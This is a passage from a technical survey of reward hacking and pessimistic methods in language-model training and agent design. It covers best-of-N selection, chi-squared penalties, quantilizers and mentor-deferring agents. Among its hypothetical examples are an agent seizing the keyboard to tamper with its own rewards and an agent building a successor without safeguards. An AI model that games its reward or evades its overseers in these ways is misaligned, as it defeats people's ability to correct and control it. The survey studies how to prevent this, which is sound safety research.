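The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied, as measured by entropy, and that this pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three policies had nearly equal entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. The paper is also inconsistent, since entropy falls as $\beta$ rises in its proposition but increases with $\beta$ in its proof sketch.

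The KL penalty in the later training stage also rose with $\beta$, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of offline training. A stronger penalty would normally reduce hacking, so it does not obviously explain the result. A better test would hold that penalty fixed, use more values of $\beta$ with repeated runs, and report the learned reward and the accuracy separately. The effect is worth testing because keeping a policy near its starting point does not correct the reward model that will later train it.

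### Hidden pessimism in training for reasoning

When developers train a language model to solve mathematics or programming problems, generating the solutions takes so long that many come from an older version of the policy. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, analysed methods that train directly on these old solutions. For a solution with advantage $A$, meaning its reward minus a baseline, the methods maximize the average of

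$$A\ln\pi(y|x)-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\Big)^2.$$

Let $\rho$ be the factor by which the best policy under this objective multiplies a solution's old probability. It satisfies

$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta},$$

where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When $\tau$ is 0, $\rho$ equals $e^{A/\beta}$, as under an ordinary KL penalty. A positive $\tau$ makes the update more cautious. For a solution with $A/\beta=5$, the factor is 148 at $\tau=0$ but only 3.7 at $\tau=1$. The policy still favours good solutions, but a few lucky samples can't take over.

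The choice of baseline determines the sign of $\tau$. Sakhi and colleagues show that the original formula for OAPL, an existing method, makes $\tau$ negative, so the update is even more aggressive than the exponential one. In practice, OAPL avoids this by using a much larger $\beta$ in the baseline than in the penalty. Sakhi and colleagues instead propose the advantage $r-\bar r+\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the solutions to the same problem, and prove that this makes $\tau$ at least 1.

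The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and solutions 32 to 256 training steps old. The new version kept improving at penalty weights so small that OAPL's responses lost their variety and its accuracy fell. However, the comparison used OAPL's original formula with a single $\beta$, so it doesn't show how much the new version improves on OAPL as its developers run it.

Unlike a cautious reward score, this pessimism protects against drawing strong conclusions from a few old samples, which can happen even when every reward is correct. If the reward model overrates a type of solution, the update still moves towards it, only more slowly.

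### How far checkable rewards remove the problem

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the code. The program scores unusual proofs and code by the same rule as familiar ones instead of extrapolating from human preferences, so it has no learned error for an ensemble to reduce.

Errors in the check can still matter, especially on hard problems. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes one in 1,000 incorrect programs. If the language model solves the problem in 1% of its attempts, about 9% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, 99% of those that pass are wrong, and training mostly rewards whatever lets incorrect programs pass. Running the same tests again doesn't help if the same programs pass each time.

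An accurate check can also be incomplete. Training for factual consistency made the summaries vague and removed their numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A perfect fact-checker would not have prevented this, so the reward would also have to measure whether the summary includes what a reader needs. Measuring that usually requires human judgment or a model trained on human judgments.

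## Choosing among sampled answers with a pessimistic score

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and only selects among its answers. Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting an excellent one, but also the chance of getting one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on one answer in a million. It gives that answer a score of 1, higher than any other, but the answer's true reward is 0. The average squared error is one millionth, and a test on 10,000 random answers would miss the flaw 99% of the time. A user who draws 100 answers per prompt gets the bad one about once in 10,000 prompts. With a million samples per prompt, the chance of drawing it rises to $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 63%, and best-of-N always selects it when it is drawn.

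### How much loss an average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how good the selected answer can be when a user knows only the reward model's average error. They measure this error on answers from the base policy $\pi_0$, the language model that writes the candidates:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y)-r(y))^2\big],$$

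where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the true one. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The result also depends on how well the base policy covers the answers of a better policy $\pi^*$. The earlier measure of coverage was the largest ratio between two probabilities, but here it is the average ratio under $\pi^*$:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If 1% of the base policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ produces only those, in their original proportions, $C$ is 100.

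Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method and any $C$ of at least 16, there are problems where the chosen answer falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ on average. A simple case shows where this expression comes from. Two kinds of answer each make up 1% of the base policy's output, and the reward model scores them equally, but one kind is worth 0.01 more. This mistake adds $0.01\times0.01^2=10^{-6}$ to the average squared error, so $\varepsilon$ is again 0.001. A user can't tell from the scores which kind is better, so picking one at random loses 0.005 on average, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

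Best-of-N can do much worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The first term reflects the risk that no good answer is in the batch. The second reflects the risk of choosing an overrated one, which is the spurious correlation of the earlier decomposition. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two terms are:

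| Answers drawn | Missing a good answer | Choosing an overrated one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second term's pessimism is justified even for 10,000 samples, because the worst arrangement of errors depends on the batch size. The one-in-a-million answer would appear in only 1% of such batches, but the same average error could come from a reward model that overrates one answer in 10,000 by 0.1, and most batches of 10,000 would include one of those.

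Huang and colleagues proved that the loss can grow with $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors. For any large $N$ there are problems, even with good coverage, on which best-of-N loses this much. They also showed that no choice of $N$ can guarantee a loss below the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 that is 0.01, while the limit for the best possible method is of the order of 0.001 when $C$ is small. In practice a user can't see at which $N$ the decline begins, and this may differ from one prompt to the next.

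With a well-chosen $N$, best-of-N is close to optimal when the largest probability ratio is no greater than the average one. This holds if answers are either right or wrong, because a policy that keeps only the right ones raises all their probabilities by the same factor.

### Separating the number of samples from the degree of caution

In best-of-N, a single number sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization. The alternative proposed by Huang and colleagues, *inference-time pessimism*, has a separate setting $\beta$ for caution. It aims to output each answer with probability

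$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program draws $N$ answers and uses their scores to calculate $\lambda$. It then goes through a batch of answers one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor after $\pi_0(y)$. The first answer it accepts is the output.

Suppose about 99% of answers score 0, 1% are correct and score 0.9, and one in a million is the worthless answer that scores 1. With $\beta=0.005$, the cut-off is 0.4. The factor is $(0.9-0.4)/0.005=100$ for a correct answer and $(1-0.4)/0.005=120$ for the worthless one. The program therefore outputs the worthless answer with a probability of about 120 in a million, no matter how many answers it draws. It accepts about one draw in 120.

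The shortfall of this method is at most of the order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes the three terms equal, so the method matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. With the numbers in the table, each term is 0.01, while the sum for best-of-N is about 0.17 at its best. But nobody knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for a real prompt, so users have to find $\beta$ by trial. Accuracy can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

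### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter than a KL penalty

The formula for $\pi(y)$ is the exact solution to a familiar kind of problem. It maximizes the average learned reward minus $\beta$ times the *chi-squared divergence* from the base policy,

$$D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

Language-model training normally uses the KL divergence instead. The two measures treat rare answers very differently:

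| Change to the base policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the best tenth of answers | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Raise a one-in-a-million answer to 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| Raise a one-in-a-billion answer to 1% | 0.15 | 50,000 |

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability rises, so making a rare answer likely increases the divergence only slightly more if the answer was a thousand times rarer to begin with. A KL limit loose enough for ordinary improvement therefore also leaves room to favor a few very rare answers. A chi-squared limit that allows ordinary improvement leaves much less room for them, because the chi-squared divergence depends on the factor itself.

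This strictness is useful because it matches the way the reward model's error is measured. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|\hat r-r|\big]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,|\hat r-r|\Big]\le\sqrt{(1+2D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 1% gives an error limit of 0.01, which is almost exactly the actual error. Limiting KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee from $\varepsilon$ alone. Sampling from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty also takes more draws. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, rejection sampling needs on the order of $e^{20}$ draws, or nearly 500 million, compared with about 20 for the chi-squared version.

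Huang and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two harder sets of questions. With the smallest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, so on this task a better reward model mattered far more than a better selection rule. The pessimistic method averaged higher in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $N$ fixed. They suspect that the gap was small because their tasks had only right and wrong answers, a setting where best-of-N should do well in theory.

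Chi-squared penalties have had mixed results in training too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with several others, including χPO, a version of DPO that combines KL and chi-squared penalties. On a summarization task with a gold reward model and weak regularization, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. Several of the others peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. But on a set of conversations judged by GPT-4, χPO's answers beat the reference answers 67% of the time, compared with 71% for plain DPO. χPO did better than DPO on one of two further benchmarks and worse on the other.

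### When errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty becomes extremely weak if very large errors are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

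Suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy raises that probability to $10/t$. For $t=1{,}000$, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the average learned reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. For $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the average again rises by about 15, but the policy changes only one answer in 100,000, so the KL divergence is just 0.0003 and users would notice no improvement. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by at most about 0.02.

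A chi-squared penalty blocks this route, because the divergence is 50,000 in the first case and 50 million in the second. It would fail if the error exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, because the chi-squared divergence for the same manoeuvre would be about $50/\sqrt t$, which also shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The average squared error is then infinite, so the guarantee of inference-time pessimism gives no useful bound. Huang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that rewards have an upper limit.

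More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, it isn't enough for the scores to be right on average at every level of quality. In their example, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A score above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from this mediocre group as from a truly excellent answer. A user who keeps only the highest scores ends up with answers worth at most about 1, as in the earlier example where 100 badly measured options crowded out 900 well-measured ones.

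To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models. The scores of texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and only one test, on random strings of words and symbols, was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the base policy, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find worse cases, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

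If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold model. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on quality, so features that raised the learned score also made the answers worse. Capping the reward would prevent the failure caused by heavy tails, but it can introduce another error. For example, a program that trades shares should account for rare, enormous gains and losses, and a capped reward would train it to ignore them.

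### Quantilizers

A more direct safeguard is to cap the factor by which any action's probability can rise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proposal of this kind by its researcher Jessica Taylor, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by their expected value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

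$$\pi(a)\le\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

If the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if the learned objective ranks every disastrous action highest. Taylor also proved that no other policy that respects the same cap achieves a higher expected value on the learned objective, as *When to use quantilization* explains.

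Best-of-N is a rough version of the same idea, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out. Choosing the best of $N$ answers makes any one answer at most $N$ times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$. The two differ when more computation allows more samples. With a million samples, best-of-N has a ceiling of a million, while the quantilizer picks at random from the top 10,000. In the opening example, the quantilizer would have about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the worthless answer, compared with 63% for best-of-N.

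The guarantee depends on how risky the base distribution is. If the base causes a disaster once in 100 actions, a $q$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that the base's true rate is below one in a million would take about three million actions without a disaster. The risk estimate must also describe the base that is actually sampled. If the risk was estimated for careful people, but the base is a language model that imitates them and proposes dangerous plans ten times as often, the correct bound is ten times as high.

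*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states the underlying assumption, which is that an unknown cost is never negative and has a limited average under the base. The method's main attraction is that nothing else about the cost has to be known. But the bound applies to one decision. If 10,000 independent decisions each carry a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 63%. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is worse than quantilizing whole plans, because making each step up to 100 times as likely could make a particular 20-step plan up to $10^{40}$ times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

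The cap limits brilliant actions as much as terrible ones. If people solve a scientific problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ solves it at most once in 10 million. Lowering $q$ would raise that limit, but it would raise the permitted risk by the same factor.

### Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers

Limits on probability treat all equally rare answers alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, because some unusual answers are really better and the reward model may score them correctly. They keep ordinary best-of-N but lower the score of each answer by a measure of its novelty:

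$$\tilde r(y)=\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T(y)$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, taken from its tenth layer, and $P(y)$ is a second network's prediction of it. The researchers train the second network on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. It predicts well for answers like those and badly for others, so its error measures how novel an answer is. Other researchers had used such errors as a bonus to make reinforcement learning agents explore, but this method uses them as a penalty. It needs no human labels and only one reward model, whereas an ensemble needs several.

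A theorem shows how the penalty could work in a simplified setting. An answer is a list of normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on only some of them. The learned reward uses those correctly but also responds to the irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant part of the learned reward varies as much as the true part, the answer with the highest learned reward out of 1,000 has an average true reward about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the truly best answer. This gap grows with $N$, but stops growing if a penalty measures the irrelevant part well enough. The theorem doesn't explain reward hacking, because even plain best-of-N keeps improving with $N$ here, only more slowly.

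In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The researchers tested GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They compared three scores: the reward alone, the penalty alone (which selects the most typical answer), and the two combined. Each entry shows the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512, in per cent:

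| Test set | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The penalty's exact weight mattered little as long as it was greater than the reward's. The choice of features mattered more. When the second network predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 75%. When the second network predicted the reward model's features more accurately, results were slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted them well for unusual answers.

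### When typicality alone does better

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best rule did not use the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, adding that score to the typicality measure cut accuracy at 512 samples from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the problems were so much harder than the reward model's training data that its score mostly reflected superficial signs of quality, such as length and detailed steps. If so, a lower bound built around that score starts from the wrong estimate, and the best penalty is one large enough to outweigh it. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model's score improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over typicality alone.

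This resembles the earlier result on bandits, where picking the most common action in an expert's data can beat using a lower confidence bound. If a language model usually solves a type of problem correctly, its typical answers are likely to be correct. The rule can't find a correct answer that the model rarely gives, and finding such answers is the main reason for drawing hundreds of samples.

Part of the gain may also come from filtering out wrongly formatted answers, which is simpler than detecting novelty. The language model was prompted to put its final number after a special marker, and some answers lacked it. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems,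 many answers contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. This could also help explain why a network trained only on answers to school mathematics problems worked so well on BigBench-Hard. A few lines of code can check for a marker, so a fairer test would discard the wrongly formatted answers before comparing the three scores.

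## Agents that must avoid outcomes never seen before

Most methods so far keep an optimizer close to existing data. An agent that acts in the open world for years will meet situations that no dataset contains, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. Its designers also can't simply list every bad outcome in the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information. The proposals in this section, most of them mathematical, aim to make an agent cautious about outcomes its designers never considered.

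### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects it to cross only dirt and grass. Suppose the robot earns 20 for reaching its target and loses 1 for every step. In use, it encounters lava and has two routes to the target: a 6-step route that crosses two squares of lava and a 10-step route around it. The designer never gave lava a value, so the short route scores 14 and the detour scores 10, and a robot that takes its reward literally drives into the lava.

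Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. A possible true reward $w$ is a list of weights on features such as types of terrain, and Bayes' rule gives it a probability of

$$P(w\mid\text{stated reward})\propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,b\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}.$$

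Here $\tilde\phi$ counts the features that the robot meets when it follows the stated reward in the training environment, and $b$ is higher for a more reliable designer. The term $Z(w)$ corrects for how easy it is to score well under $w$ in that environment. No training route contains lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponent nor $Z(w)$. The stated reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

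If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square, the short route is worth −6, 14 or 34. The average is still 14, so a robot that maximizes the average also drives into the lava. The researchers' robot instead compares the worst cases, −6 for the short route and 10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. If one option's features are all coded as zero, its reward is zero under every possible reward function, so a worst-case planner picks it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to the average features in training worked best in the team's trials. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the plausible reward functions.

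The small simulated maps used for testing contained 5% lava, while the training maps had none. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no "lava" feature and only had 50 noisy numbers for each square. The task became much harder when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

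The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. The method assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates, which were all linear in the features. The robot also knew its map, so it was uncertain only about the value of what was on it.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent may also be wrong about what its actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that starts with a large set of world models and updates its belief in each one using Bayes' rule. A model's predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent never has to see the same situation twice.

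At each step, the agent takes its most probable models until their combined share of belief exceeds a number $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. Suppose there are four models and two options:

| World model | Belief | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
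| 4 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.95$, two models cover only 0.90 of the belief, so the agent adds the third and reaches 0.98. The worst case is then 0.7 for the familiar action and 0.8 for the new one, so the agent takes the new action and ignores the disaster that only the fourth model predicts. With $\beta=0.99$, the agent must also include the fourth model, so it stays with the familiar action. If the third model predicted the disaster instead of the fourth, the agent would reject the new action even with $\beta=0.95$, although that action's average value would still be 0.83.

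Such an agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It would be dangerous for the agent to explore on its own after deployment, as NEUBAY does, when mistakes are permanent. An agent can be sure of eventually finding the best policy in an arbitrary world only if it tries every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

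The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if this amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.7, the agent defers with 10% probability. It always defers if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

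### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided a program with limited time and memory could detect it from the agent's history and next action. The theorem applies even if nobody has written that program or thought of the event.

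The proof gives every world a twin. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ behave exactly like it until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If the twin is among the models that count, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or leaves the step to the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

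$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior probability.

If the fourth model in the table is such a twin, with a prior probability of 0.02, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives no guarantee, but a $\beta$ of 0.999 guarantees safety with a probability of 95%. Any $\beta$ above 0.98 would include the twin at the start, but misleading evidence can lower the agent's belief in the true world, and the twin's probability falls with it. The chance that the twin's probability ever drops to 0.001, a twentieth of its starting value, is at most 5%.

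The theorem restricts only who takes the last step to an outcome never seen before. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns twice as much reward. For every $\beta$, the agent learns to pick heads more often than tails. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. At a high $\beta$, the theorem implies that the mentor usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. A mentor may still complete a dangerous course of action that the agent has almost finished, even if the mentor would never have started it.

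### The price of the guarantee

All of these results assume that the agent's models include the true world and that the policies it considers for the mentor include the mentor's actual policy. If the true world is missing, the agent's leading models can all make the same false prediction, like an ensemble with a shared error. The assumption is mild if the agent considers all computable worlds, but its beliefs are then impossible to compute, and restricting it to a small set of worlds to make computation possible makes the assumption much stronger.

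The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability with each extra bit in its program, the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, and detecting $E$ takes another 20. The twin's prior probability is then $2^{-1020}$, and limiting the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ within about $10^{-309}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act first, until the agent is nearly certain of the true world. Only the 20 bits would then matter, and $\beta$ could be about $10^{-8}$ below 1. But designers would have to choose $\beta$ without knowing how complex the worst outcomes are. The theorems also don't give how many steps the agent needs to match the mentor, or how many times it will ask.

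There is also no proof that the agent would do much better than a human mentor in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about tampering. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. One model equates the reward with the number typed and another with the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that counts both models would see little value in this, because it would leave the operator dissatisfied. They warn that such a reassuring argument needs more rigour than the worry it answers.

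### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for a simpler agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from a change and much to lose.

The agent maximizes its average predicted value and hands control to a mentor whenever that value falls to −1 or below. If $p$ is the probability that every reward from now on will be $-L$, the value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The mentor therefore takes over by the time $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, or 0.2% if $L$ is 999. The prior covers every computable world, including those that seem normal until some event $E$ occurs and then give $-L$ forever. It assigns such a world a higher probability when the program that detects $E$ is shorter.

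Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects $E$, and $C$ is a constant. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one doesn't depend on how complex the true world is. A larger $L$ also covers repeats. If $L$ is 100 times the required minimum, a mentor has to cause the first nine occurrences.

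The mentors also explore for the agent, at random times and for longer and longer stretches. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. With their schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

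More safety weakens the performance guarantee. Each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the required $L$, and the main terms of the performance bound grow with $L^2$. Ignoring $C$, protection against events that take 20 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about a million. The bound is then uninformative before $10^{38}$ steps, although the agent may do far better than the bound.

The agent can't be computed exactly. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve superhuman results that no mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent could build a successor without the same safeguards, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. Their theorem covers this case only if a short enough program can detect that the agent is building such a successor.

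Alternatively, a person could watch the agent and block dangerous actions. That person would have to recognize every catastrophe in advance, whereas a mentor only has to know one safe action.

### When an agent has to keep asking

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use beliefs about the world. At each step, it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes these probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

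Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar inputs. Using the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$ adds at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs to the risk. Even with this assumption, they prove that for any algorithm that asks the mentor on a share of inputs that falls to zero, there are problems on which its probability of catastrophe approaches 100%, although the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe.

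Their proof divides the range of inputs into sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can only guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of 0.0025%, which the assumption allows when the constant is 1 and the inputs range from 0 to 1, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

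This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's results, in which the agent also asks less and less often. They consider one fixed world that has some prior probability. In the construction by Plaut and colleagues, the number of sections grows with the number of steps, so longer tasks are also more complex.

An agent can be made safe if its mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. An example is braking whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, provided that the inputs aren't too concentrated around that distance. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that predict the mentor's answers wrongly. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action on a similar input. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. As the planned number of steps grows,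 both the share of steps on which the agent asks and the *total* added risk of catastrophe go to zero. The usual guarantee in learning theory is weaker. It is only that the average loss per step goes to zero, which still allows disaster to be certain over a long enough period.

### Environments that an agent can't reset

In that setting, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where actions have lasting effects. In the paper's example of the difficulty, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high rewards forever, and the other to "Hell", with low rewards forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which.

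Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it did in the states it reached. An agent stuck permanently in a terrible state therefore counted as successful, because no agent could do better there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

They show that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never sees the risks, so its guarantee holds for every definition of risk that fits the similarity assumption. One such definition is the chance of ending up in different states from the mentor's. If this risk totals at most $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the agent loses at most about $T\delta$ in reward, so its average loss per step goes to zero as $\delta$ does.

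The number of questions grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent running for a million steps would ask questions on 3% of them with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues call these rates "only barely sublinear" and suggest that an initial offline dataset could reduce them greatly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

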